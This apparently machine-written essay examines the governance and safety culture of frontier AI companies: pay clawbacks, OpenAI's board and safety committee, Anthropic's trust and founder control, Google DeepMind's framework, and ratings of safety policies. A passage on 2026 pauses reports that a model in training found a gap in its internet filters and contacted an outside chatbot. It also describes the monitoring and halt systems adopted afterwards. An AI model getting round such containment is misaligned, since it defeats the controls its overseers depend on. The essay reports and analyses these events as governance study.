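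Companies also help create the pressure they are under. A courier who promises to cross the city in ten minutes can't blame the deadline for his speeding. Likewise, a lab that orders vast amounts of computing on the assumption that every model will be on time has made its own delays more expensive. OpenAI's exit agreements discouraged former staff from speaking, which made the public less likely to hear about a failure and so reduced the share of the harm that OpenAI could expect to bear. Pay is also partly a company's own choice. The philosopher Seumas Miller, whose theory *Incorporating virtue* discusses, counts sanctions among the things that make up an organisation, and for a business these include its incentive schemes. If he is right, a bonus for shipping is part of what the company is like, so explaining conduct by the bonus does not replace explaining it by character.

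### Evidence that would separate the two

One test is to watch the same company as the pressure changes. If incentives explain its conduct, it should become more careful soon after a rival stumbles or new money arrives, whereas a habit of dismissing warnings should persist. Anthropic's stock market listing could allow this comparison, because investors will react publicly to every missed deadline. The test isn't conclusive, because giving way under pressure can itself be a stable trait.

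Comparing different companies under the same pressure is therefore more informative, but only if the pressure is similar. Google can pay for research out of its advertising profits, while Anthropic depends more on investors, so a difference in their conduct may not reflect a difference in character. A better comparison would look at what several companies do in the weeks after the same launch by a rival. The pressure also has to be moderate. In the table, the three companies behave identically when the delay costs 0.2 or 4, and an observer who saw only those cases would wrongly conclude that the companies were alike.

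Shao (2026), in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, reports that Google repeatedly delayed its flagship model while releasing smaller ones at record speed. The delays are evidence of care under pressure if Google was repairing a safety problem, but only of ordinary business sense if the model was not good enough to sell.

### Pay that a company can take back

Banks had a similar problem before the financial crisis of 2008. A trader could keep the bonus for a deal that lost a fortune three years later. After the crisis, European rules made banks hold back at least 40 per cent of the bonuses of staff who took major risks, and 60 per cent of the largest bonuses, for at least three years. A bank could cancel the deferred part if losses or misconduct came to light. From 2015, British rules also required banks to be able to recover bonuses for seven years after awarding them.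 In the United States, Wells Fargo took back tens of millions of dollars from its former chief executive after staff trying to meet sales targets had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission.

The effects are hard to measure because regulators tightened many other rules at the same time. In a laboratory experiment published by the Bank of England in 2018, Qun Harris and colleagues found that people took less risk when they could lose their bonus later, but that the effect weakened when the bonus also depended on hitting a target. That is discouraging for a company that pays people to meet launch dates. In a theoretical model by the economists Florian Hoffmann, Roman Inderst and Marcus Opp, moderate deferral of pay can make managers more careful, but very strict requirements backfire.

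American stock exchanges require listed companies to recover executives' bonuses that were based on misstated accounts. This rule covers Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, and would cover Anthropic, which has applied to join the Nasdaq, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). But the rule applies to accounting errors rather than accidents, and it is unclear whether any frontier AI company can take back pay after a safety failure. OpenAI's old exit papers did threaten to take back equity, but for refusing to sign an agreement rather than for causing harm.

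In some ways AI companies have moved in the opposite direction from banks. Regular share sales let staff cash out before anyone knows how the models they built will turn out. In December 2025 OpenAI also stopped making new employees wait six months for their first shares. According to HR Grapevine's *OpenAI scraps six-month equity cliff for new hires* (2025), the company wanted them to take risks without fear of being dismissed before they received any shares. The change could help safety as well as harm it, since a new tester can now object to a launch without risking those first shares.

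Recovering salaries and annual bonuses would have little effect on the people at the top. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, earned $18 million in 2025, according to *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year* (Stanciuc, 2026). But *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) puts the founders' combined fortune at about $200 billion, an average of nearly $29 billion each. Losing a year's pay would cost Amodei less than a thousandth of that average, so a serious penalty would have to include his shares.

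What triggers a pay penalty matters as much as its size. If staff lose money whenever an accident comes to light, they have a reason to hide accidents. A safer scheme would penalise people for concealing a test result or overriding a safeguard without permission, and protect the pay of anyone who reports a problem. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, recommends clear consequences for unauthorised overrides. He also wants finance chiefs to work out, before a board approves a launch, how a 90-day delay would affect the company's cash, its obligations to customers and its employees' pay. This would at least show the board whether people would lose pay under its bonus scheme if the launch were delayed.

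## Boards, trusts and the power to stop a launch

A board must be able to order a 90-day delay even when it knows what the delay would cost, and legal authority may not be enough. Directors often hear about a danger only from the executives who want to launch, and they may lose their seats if they object. A governance arrangement changes how a company tends to behave only if someone has the power to stop a launch, learns of the danger in time and can object without being removed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have tried quite different arrangements.

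### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. When it created a business in 2019 to raise money, the nonprofit's board kept control and owed its duty to the mission rather than to investors. On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave hardly any details. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, and Mira Murati, whom the board had just made interim chief executive. Within five days Altman was back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him had lost their seats.

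Fricker's comparison of procedures to a skeleton, in *Can There Be Institutional Virtues?*, fits this case unusually well. The directors had the legal power they needed, but almost nobody who would have had to carry out their decision was willing to do so. The employees had a financial motive as well as loyalty, because the crisis threatened a planned sale of staff shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. In their defence, the board was asking them to accept the removal of a popular leader without telling them why.

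The crisis is weaker evidence about safety than people often assume. After a review by the law firm WilmerHale, OpenAI announced in March 2024 that Altman's dismissal had resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. However, Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the board might not have known about a dangerous launch in time to stop it.

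Dismissing the chief executive is also a clumsy way to object to a launch. A board with no other power will usually do nothing, and the executives will know this.

### A power that is easier to use

In September 2024 OpenAI gave its board's Safety and Security Committee a more modest power, the authority to delay launches over safety concerns, Peters reports in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*. A committee can delay one model for a month without starting a dispute over who runs the company.

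The committee's position soon came into doubt, because OpenAI planned a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control. Twelve former employees filed a brief in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, arguing that the plan would encourage the company to cut more corners on safety, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI decided to leave the nonprofit in control. When it completed the restructuring in October, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owned about 26 per cent of the business and kept the right to appoint and remove the business's directors. The safety committee stayed with the foundation and can halt a release. On safety questions, the directors of the business must consider only the mission, not the shareholders' profits.

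These powers are stronger than the former employees had feared. But seven of the foundation's eight directors at the time also sat on the business's board, so they were largely overseeing themselves. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee.

The committee also depends on the information it receives. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and the committee oversees those decisions. So the advisory group, unlike the committee, cannot stop a launch. If the leaders reject a recommendation and describe the disagreement to the committee as minor, the committee may see no reason to step in. OpenAI could reduce this risk by automatically sending the committee every rejected recommendation, with the advisory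 group's reasons in its own words.

Other companies are often vaguer. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared the published safety policies of 12 AI companies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found that most companies say they "may consider" serious steps such as pausing development, and leave unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors. Written rules can understate or overstate what a company does, but staff will find it harder to get a launch stopped if they don't know who has the power to stop it.

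### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is better evidence than its documents. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it was developing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. The Preparedness Framework required this, because a model rated critical needs safeguards during development as well as at release. OpenAI acted before it was sure of the rating. In September it confirmed the rating, its first at that level, and wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release.

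OpenAI also went beyond the framework. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for the latest models the company planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models being watched.

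A second pause began after 20 September, when a model in training found a gap in the filters meant to keep it off the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a risk is acceptable. Because OpenAI had written the assumption down, one successful connection was enough to show that the argument no longer held. In 1985, by contrast, NASA explained away a similar warning about its O-rings and continued its flights.

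The pause ended on 1 October. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved and planned to start a new run instead. Starting over is a setback for a company in a race, and outsiders seem to have learned of the escape from OpenAI's own report.

The pauses show that OpenAI can stop, which counts against the idea that competition leaves a company no choice and against the stronger versions of David Robinson's charge. But each pause lasted only weeks, and both came after the break-in at Hugging Face, when the company was under intense scrutiny. OpenAI also describes them as company decisions, so they are evidence about its managers more than about the committee's ability to overrule them. A harder test of that ability would be a stop that the committee ordered and the managers opposed.

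### What the new controls change

In November OpenAI turned some of these emergency measures into standing rules. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release, and a model must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next. The middle stage matters because a model that staff use in their ordinary work can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A company that reviewed models only before public release would miss this stage, when an accident could harm outsiders as well as the company.

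Researchers now train the most capable models without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that its model has got online anyway. A central system called Control Room can halt any research job. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, models stop producing output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The halt works through the infrastructure that runs the models, so researchers do not need to build a stop function into their own programs.

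The 35 seconds start only once a person or an automatic rule has decided to stop. In September the alarm sounded within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the run continued for two and a half hours. Control Room solves the problem if staff spent that time looking for a way to stop the run, but a faster switch would have saved very little time if they were deciding whether to stop it.

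The models stop if Control Room itself breaks down, a less conspicuous feature that may matter more. Previously, when the safety system failed, a dangerous run continued and people outside the company bore the risk. Now researchers lose working time, so the company has a strong reason to keep the system working. This changes what OpenAI does by default, regardless of who is on duty.

Of the three parts of de Rooij and de Bruin's test (selection, support and remedies), OpenAI has mostly improved its remedies. It has also improved support somewhat, since any employee can propose that the company publish an incident, and the advisory group settles disagreements. The new rules do much less about selection, since the advisory group still consists of OpenAI's leaders, who are responsible for delivering launches.

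Parts of the programme are also still only planned. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, says that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it is harder to argue rigorously about AI models than about aircraft or reactors.

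### Safety policies as resolutions

A company that publishes a safety policy resembles a person who resolves to stop drinking. The philosopher Richard Holton argues that people form resolutions because they expect to be tempted and don't trust the judgement they will have at that moment. On his account, weakness of will is giving up a resolution too readily. A drinker who has a glass at a party may sincerely think, by then, that one glass is a good idea. That doesn't excuse the drinker, because the resolution was meant to withstand that change of mind. But someone who resolved to run every morning and gives it up after injuring a knee isn't weak-willed, since the resolution was never meant to overcome an injury.

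Companies often revise their policies, sometimes for good reason and sometimes because the old commitment has become inconvenient. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the longest history of revision. Its main versions changed as follows.

| Version | What it promised or changed |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Set safety levels modelled on those of biology laboratories, and promised to pause training if the safeguards for the next level were not ready |
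| 2.0, October 2024 | Described thresholds and procedures in more detail, but allowed six months of further fine-tuning between tests instead of three |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Stopped requiring the third level of security to withstand sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Dropped the promise to pause regardless of what rivals do, and added a public safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review in some cases |

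The second version looks mostly like learning. Anthropic had tried to follow the first for a year, admitted to small breaches such as finishing one set of tests three days late, and wanted rules that it could apply more flexibly. The change of May 2025 is harder to defend, because Anthropic made it about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that level of security. The change may still have been sensible, since hardly any company can stop a determined insider with high-level access. But a company that concludes just before a deadline that one of its rules is unreasonable should at least suspect that the deadline affected its judgement.

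Anthropic gave several reasons for version 3.0. Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had not introduced the rules it had hoped for, and some of the strongest protections were beyond what one company could achieve alone. The first reason reflects something Anthropic learned about testing, but Jared Kaplan's argument about rivals rests on a risk everyone knew about in 2023, that competitors might race ahead.

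Anthropic has a better defence than this suggests. It had always hoped that rivals and governments would adopt similar rules, and earlier versions of the policy allowed it to relax its safeguards in extreme cases if a competitor went ahead without them. Someone who stays seated at a concert, hoping that everyone else will too, isn't weak-willed for standing up once the rows in front have. But the new version made rivals' behaviour part of the normal rule, rather than grounds for an exception in extreme cases.

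OpenAI announced a similar exception for risky releases by rivals in April 2025. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* reports that the company also promised to keep its own safeguards "more protective". Announcing an exception in advance is more honest than breaking a promise later. But Stelling and colleagues warn that if several companies measure their risks against each other's, they can all lower their standards together without any of them breaking a promise.

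The revision that OpenAI announced in August 2026 tightened its rules instead. The company called its framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for models that could hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI acted on new information at considerable cost to itself, which is a clear case of learning. There is no need to suspect that temptation led it to slow itself down, though stricter rules aren't always wiser, and a company might rightly relax a rule that wasted its safety staff's time.

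How free a company should be to revise its own policies depends on how well it judges under pressure. Suppose a policy requires a company to pause on ten occasions, and that pausing is right on seven of them and pointless on three. A company that always obeys pauses needlessly three times. If its executives reconsider each time with a launch waiting, they might correctly skip the three pointless pauses but also talk themselves out of four necessary ones. Reconsidering is then worthwhile only if a wrong launch does less than three-quarters as much harm as a pointless pause. If the company instead asked people with nothing to gain from the launch, and they skipped the three pointless pauses and only one necessary one, reconsidering would be worthwhile as long as a wrong launch did less than three times as much harm as a pointless pause. With the most powerful models, a wrong launch could do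 far more harm than that, so even quite good judges might do better to obey the policy.

Holton's drinker can also ask a friend to take away the bottle, but companies have few equivalents. Stelling and colleagues note that Californian law lets the state fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework. That maximum is less than a hundred-thousandth of the $131 billion Anthropic had on hand. Companies could more easily discipline themselves by explaining every change to their commitments. Employees who joined a company because of its promises can fairly ask for an explanation, much as the parties to a joint commitment can. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification. Without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is correcting a commitment or backing away from it.

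### A laboratory inside Google

Google DeepMind has neither a controlling nonprofit nor a trust. After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders spent years trying to negotiate more legal independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the talks had failed. DeepMind is part of Alphabet, a public company whose directors answer to its shareholders.

The laboratory does have its own rules, the Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024. The framework sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. When a model approaches one of these levels, staff prepare a response, and internal bodies such as the Responsibility and Safety Council and the AGI Safety Council review it. Google has since extended the framework to cover large internal deployments and models that might manipulate people or resist human control.

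The members of these councils are probably better placed than any outside director to understand a danger, but they work for the company whose launch they may have to oppose. An executive can overrule them, and the public would probably never hear of it. However, Google may find it easier than its rivals to afford a delayed launch, because advertising revenue covers its expenses. A company with plenty of money and weak formal checks could therefore be more careful than one with an elaborate trust and large debts.

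No one outside Google's management holds the company to its promises when its priorities change. In 2018, after staff protested against a military contract, Google promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped the promise in February 2025, citing global competition for AI leadership and arguing that democracies should lead. No independent body had to approve the change, even though Google had made the promise partly to withstand commercial and political pressure to do military work. Supporters can call the change learning, since the world had become more dangerous.

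### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to avoid depending entirely on either investors or managers. The trustees may not directly own shares in the company, and they now elect a majority of its directors. Several have run other organisations while serving, so they have their own careers and lose little if the company dislikes their decisions. That makes saying no cheap, but it also means they have limited time and rely heavily on the company to tell them what is happening. (Outside evaluators could help if they reported to the trustees directly.)

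There is no public case of Anthropic's trust blocking a launch. It may never have needed to, or it may be unwilling to even when it should. Anthropic's policy required the board to approve revisions after consulting the trust, so the people meant to resist pressure had a chance to object before the company dropped its promise to pause. Outsiders can't tell whether they found the reasons for the change convincing or were unable to prevent it.

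Day-to-day safety decisions depend on other people. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic by far the highest score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk, 75 per cent against a median of zero. In 2024 the company gave that job to Kaplan, one of its founders. He knows the science and has the standing to stop a launch, but he also has billions of dollars in shares, so the company does well at supporting the role but less well at choosing who fills it.

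In August 2026, *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reported that Anthropic wanted to protect its founders from outside shareholders. According to Fortune, the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October gives a single share 50.1 per cent of the votes on almost everything except the directors whom the trust elects. A company that belongs to the seven founders holds that share. The founders keep this power even if they give away 80 per cent of their own shares, as each has pledged to do. They lose it only after the number of founders in the holding company has been below three for 90 days.

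### The argument over founder control

The best argument for this arrangement is that ordinary shareholders would punish caution. A fund that holds shares for six months gains little from preventing an accident six years away, and it can sell if a launch is delayed. Founders who can't lose a vote are free to wait. They can also keep promises that investors never made, and they are easy to hold responsible because nobody can claim that shareholders forced them to act. The pledges also help a little, since founders who intend to give away most of their shares have less reason to chase a higher share price. But at the average fortune of nearly $29 billion, each would still keep almost $6 billion.

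Critics can reply that the same votes protect founders from shareholders who want more caution. Pension funds own shares in nearly every large company, so they would lose heavily if one AI company damaged the whole economy, and they might sensibly press it to slow down. At Anthropic they could not win a vote against the founders. The effects of founder control also depend on who the founders are. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half of the votes at Alphabet. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and if New Mexico's account of the company's documents is fair, he approved chatbots for minors after his safety staff had warned him about them. Founder control makes a company's conduct reflect its founder's character more closely, whether careful or reckless, so that character becomes better evidence of the company's own. It also removes one way for others to correct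 the founder.

A deeper objection comes from Philip Pettit, whose account of freedom Fricker uses in *Can There Be Institutional Virtues?*. Pettit holds that people are unfree if someone can interfere with their lives at will, even if that person never does. A wife whose husband may legally abuse her is not free, however kind he is, because she would have no remedy if he changed. She needs the standing power to contest how he treats her. By this standard, it isn't enough that Anthropic's founders are conscientious and have so far used their power well. The people their models might harm have no vote, and must rely on the founders' good character or on someone who can overrule the founders.

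Anthropic's defenders can point to its trust, which is meant to check the founders. A board with a majority chosen by people without shares could in principle replace a founder as chief executive, and Meta has nothing comparable. The filing allows the trust to be amended, so how well this check works depends on who can amend it. The founders could weaken the trust if their votes count towards an amendment.

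None of this protects Anthropic from what happened at OpenAI. If the directors appointed by the trust dismissed Dario Amodei tomorrow, his staff could threaten to leave, and the company could not survive long without them because it has committed so much money to computing. The directors would have a better chance of prevailing if they had already told the staff what would lead the board to act, and had already stopped something smaller.

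## How a company's character can be measured

Directors who want to act before a crisis need to know whether their company is becoming more or less careful. They can't judge this from their impressions of the chief executive or from a single accident. Researchers have looked for better evidence in employees' descriptions of their employers, records of corporate misconduct and companies' published policies.

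### What employees complain about

Psychologists identified the "big five" personality traits, such as conscientiousness and extroversion, partly by assuming that if people differ in some important way, ordinary language will have a word for it. They collected words for traits, asked people to rate themselves or others on each one, and looked for words whose ratings were correlated. People who are rated as gregarious are usually rated as sociable too, so the two words probably describe one trait.

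*The epistemic vices of corporations* (Meyer, 2023) adapted this method to companies. Meyer analysed the sections on the downsides of the job in 1.3 million anonymous reviews that people wrote of their employers on the website Glassdoor. The reviews covered 868 American companies from 2008 to 2020. A program found 960 adjectives that appeared at least once in every 10,000 reviews. Meyer and two other researchers independently picked out the ones that people use to criticise how an organisation handles information, such as "disorganized" and "rigid" but not "stressful" or "large". They agreed fairly well and settled on 82.

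Some of these words were so rare that a single reviewer could have changed a company's score. Meyer therefore used a program that learns which words appear in similar contexts. For each adjective, the program found the five closest words, including common misspellings, and Meyer counted all six as one cluster. This produced a table with a row for each company and a column for each of the 82 clusters.

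Meyer then applied factor analysis, a statistical method for finding columns that rise and fall together. For example, when reviewers call a company "chaotic", they also tend to call it "disorganized" and "unstructured", so a single factor can stand for all three words. Meyer dropped the clusters that fitted no factor well or fitted several, which left 31. Six factors accounted for 69 per cent of the variation in them, and Meyer interpreted each factor as a vice.

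| Vice | What employees complain about | Where they usually locate the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Incompetence | People can't do their jobs well | Groups of people, often managers |
| Dishonesty | The company lies or misleads | Groups of people, often managers |
| Ambiguity | Messages conflict and roles are unclear | Groups of people, often managers |
| Unreliability | The company has no dependable way to gather, share or store information | Systems and processes |
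| Fragmentation | Layers of hierarchy and departmental politics block information | Structures |
| Complexity | Convoluted processes get in the way of sharing knowledge | Systems and processes |

Meyer argues that only a collective can have the vices of fragmentation and complexity. This is plausible for fragmentation, since a single person has no departments to keep apart. It is less convincing for complexity. Meyer reasons that sharing knowledge requires other people, but lying also requires someone else, and one person can still be dishonest.

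The findings give some support to non-summative accounts, because employees often blame the way their company works rather than their colleagues. But the findings are only evidence of how employees talk. Cordell could accept every complaint about a convoluted review process and still call the process a bad structural feature rather than a vice.

The figure of 69 per cent is also less impressive than it seems, because it covers only the 31 clusters that remained after Meyer dropped 51 others. The clusters also overlap. The four that make up dishonesty list 24 words in total, but only 12 different ones, so a single word in a review can count towards several clusters, and their scores were bound to rise together.

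Arrogance did not emerge as a separate vice, although "arrogant" appeared among the words for incompetence. Meyer suggests that such vices may be uncommon in companies, or that employees who share them may not notice them. A simpler possibility is that all the companies were equally arrogant, since factor analysis detects only differences between companies. For the same reason, it could not reveal a vice that every AI company shared.

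The data do not separate AI companies from others, and they end before Anthropic was founded. A new study of AI companies would have other problems. One reviewer described an employer as "still a little disorganized from growing so quickly". The same may have been true of OpenAI when it tripled its staff in a year, and such a fault may be temporary. Exit agreements like those OpenAI once used would make reviews too favorable, and Glassdoor does not systematically check that reviewers worked where they claim. Employees are well placed to know whether bad news reaches their managers, but most can't tell whether a launch was an unjustified risk.

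### What regulators have punished

Misconduct records show what companies did rather than how their employees felt about them. Meyer and Choo (2023), in *Harming by Deceit*, used a database of almost half a million cases that American federal agencies had resolved since 2000. They took the ten cases with the highest penalties in each of eight types of offence. These 80 cases, from 2000 to 2020, drew $236 billion in penalties, more than a third of the database's total.

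Meyer and Choo looked for epistemic malevolence, which they define as a settled tendency to deceive people into decisions that cause harm. For example, the bank Merrill Lynch told investors that the home loans behind its securities had gone to people who were likely to repay them, although its own checks had found serious defects in as many as 55 per cent of the loans in one pool. Investors bought the securities and lost billions. American Electric Power broke pollution limits and then tried to hide it, but this does not count because the pollution had already done the harm. Meyer and Choo found epistemic malevolence in 48 of the 80 cases (60 per cent).

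In nine of the 48 cases, the companies used a strategy that Meyer and Choo call sowing doubt, in which a company disputes information that outsiders already have. Purdue Pharma did this when independent studies showed that opioids were addictive. In the other 39, companies exploited trust by hiding, obscuring or falsifying information that only they had. Toyota, for example, suppressed its engineers' evidence that some of its cars could accelerate unintentionally. A dishonest AI company would have many opportunities to exploit trust, because outsiders can test a public model but usually have to take the company's word for what happened during training.

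Meyer and Choo also looked for signs of a lasting disposition. They asked whether several people had kept up the deceit for a long time, and whether regulators had penalised the company more than once for the same kind of misconduct. Both were true in 45 of the 48 cases.

This is weaker evidence of bad character than it seems, because large companies have more chances to offend. Suppose a small firm can expect 0.1 penalties of a certain kind in 20 years, and a company 50 times its size, with equally careful staff, can expect five. If penalties occur independently, the small firm has about a 0.5 per cent chance of becoming a repeat offender in that time, and the large one about a 96 per cent chance. A fairer test would compare penalties per employee or per sale. Long-running schemes also tend to attract larger penalties, so choosing the largest penalties makes the deceit more likely to look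 habitual.

The 60 per cent figure does not mean that most companies are deceitful, just as a survey of prisoners cannot show how many people commit crimes. Meyer and Choo warn against using their sample to estimate how common the vice is. They add that agencies prefer cases in which they can prove a motive, which makes deliberate deceit look more common than it is, even among offenders.

A similar record for AI companies would have to rely heavily on incidents the companies report themselves, so simply counting incidents would make the most candid company look the worst.

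### What companies put in writing

Published policies are much easier to compare, because most leading companies now have them. Stelling and colleagues completed an assessment of 12 safety frameworks in December 2025. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, from 0 per cent for not mentioning the matter to 100 per cent for an exemplary commitment. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that copied the best commitment on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

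Three of the criteria concern culture. On leadership tone, Anthropic, xAI, Amazon and the Emirati company G42 each scored 50 per cent, while Meta and Google DeepMind scored 10. On risk culture, eight of the 12 companies scored 10 per cent or lower. The chip maker NVIDIA scored highest, at 75, for promising regular safety drills and making attention to risk part of engineers' daily work. On speaking up, Anthropic and G42 scored 90. Anthropic had promised an anonymous way to report breaches, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board for complaints about the executive in charge of the policy. OpenAI scored 25 because its framework mentioned a whistleblower policy but did not rule out retaliation.

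The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses a wider range of evidence. Its latest edition, published in July, covers nine companies and 37 indicators, including benchmark results, outside testing, past incidents and whether employees seem able to report concerns safely. Seven experts graded the companies from A to F. The table compares the two assessments for the five best-known frontier AI companies.

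| Company | Framework score | Framework score for risk governance | Index grade | Index grade for governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | C | C- |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | F | F |

The overall rankings are almost the same, but they are not independent. Both rely mostly on what companies publish, and the index borrowed its criteria for safety frameworks from SaferAI, the nonprofit behind the other assessment. (SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework, which came third of the 12.)

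A company's grade can also change for reasons other than its conduct. xAI fell from a D to an F in about half a year. Its conduct may have got worse, but it had also, for the first time, not answered the index's questionnaire, the panel had gained a member, and the index had added indicators for incidents and military work. The experts on the panel could weight the indicators as they liked. Their individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't check how far they agreed.

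Even so, repeating the assessment can reveal a trend that a single edition would miss. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

### Good policies and careless companies

A measure is valid if it measures what it is supposed to. The main threat to the validity of these ratings is that a document shows what a company is willing to write, which may not match what it does. xAI matched Anthropic on leadership tone partly by writing that it "seriously considers safety and security while developing and advancing AI models". It also scored 50 per cent for risk culture, for a framework that said the company might ask employees how they expected AI to develop. Yet the index's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety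 team at xAI. Stelling and colleagues themselves point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite committing to share its test results.

A company can have a good policy and still weaken it in practice. The Future of Life Institute, for example, considers Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but thinks Meta has undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

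A published framework can also understate the care a company's staff take. Google DeepMind's vague framework may do this, since a company's lawyers have good reason to avoid firm promises. Stelling and colleagues accept both possibilities, but argue that companies should document these practices publicly. Public documentation is a fair way to judge a company's accountability, but a less reliable guide to its character.

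Published criteria also make a rating easier to game. Stelling and colleagues suggest improvements for every company on every criterion, and a company could adopt much of the suggested wording in a week without changing what anyone does.

The index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broad tests and its work with outside testers. Evidence collection ended on 3 June 2026, about a month before the break-in at Hugging Face. One failure does not refute the grade, but the grade was based mostly on how much OpenAI tested, and the break-in happened because of how it ran a test. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it may undervalue safety culture because it focuses on practices it can document.

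### From pathological to generative

Safety researchers have a way to describe what the documents miss. The sociologist Ron Westrum classified organisations by how they treat information, from "pathological" ones, where people suffer for bringing bad news, to "generative" ones, where everyone looks for it. The psychologist Patrick Hudson and colleagues later developed this into a five-rung ladder, drawing on interviews with oil company executives. In an AI company, the rungs might look like this.

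| Rung | What happens when a tester reports a strange result |
|---|---|
| Pathological | A manager tells the tester to drop it, and the tester's career suffers |
| Reactive | Nobody does much until an accident, after which everybody does |
| Calculative | Staff log the result, complete the required forms and carry on if the forms are in order |
| Proactive | A team looks for the cause before anything goes wrong |
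| Generative | Colleagues at every level welcome the report, and a junior employee can stop the work |

A company on the calculative rung might publish the best framework, because it is good at procedures. Someone has to see what happens inside the company to distinguish it from a generative one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors examine a company as a whole, with access to its internal records and staff. It notes that outside assessments rarely cover safety culture, although interviews might reveal, for example, "a culture of corner-cutting in specific areas".

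Nuclear regulators have more experience of assessing safety culture. According to *Affirmative safety* (2024), the International Atomic Energy Agency assesses nuclear plants on things such as leaders' commitment, training, communication, risk reporting and safety funding. The paper suggests that AI developers could be required to show evidence of a good safety culture, or to score highly enough in an independent assessment. But if a score decided whether a company could launch a model, managers would have a strong reason to coach their staff before assessors interviewed them.

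Auditors could make coaching less useful by tracing past events. For example, they could choose 30 past alerts at random, including some that came to nothing, and follow each one from the person who noticed it to the person who decided what to do. At OpenAI, tracing the message board that one team saw in May 2026 would have shown that the people handling a related incident in July had never heard of the board. Auditors could also ask managers and junior staff separately who can stop a test. Kroll and colleagues describe a safety culture as one in which a junior pilot can override a senior pilot when safety requires it. If managers claim that anyone can stop a test, but nobody can name a junior employee who has, the company probably belongs on a lower rung than its managers think.

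The ladder also has limits. One company can be on several rungs at once, with a proactive security team and a reactive product team. OpenAI looked reactive when it tightened its rules after the break-in, but more proactive in September, when it paused because one written assumption had failed. Auditors may also see only what the company wants them to see. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of confidence in an audit, and think only the highest, which is not yet feasible, could rule out serious deception by the company.

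### Testing for a stable trait

Even a perfect audit would describe a company at only one point in time. To find out whether a company has a lasting character, researchers would need to observe it repeatedly, in different situations and under different people.

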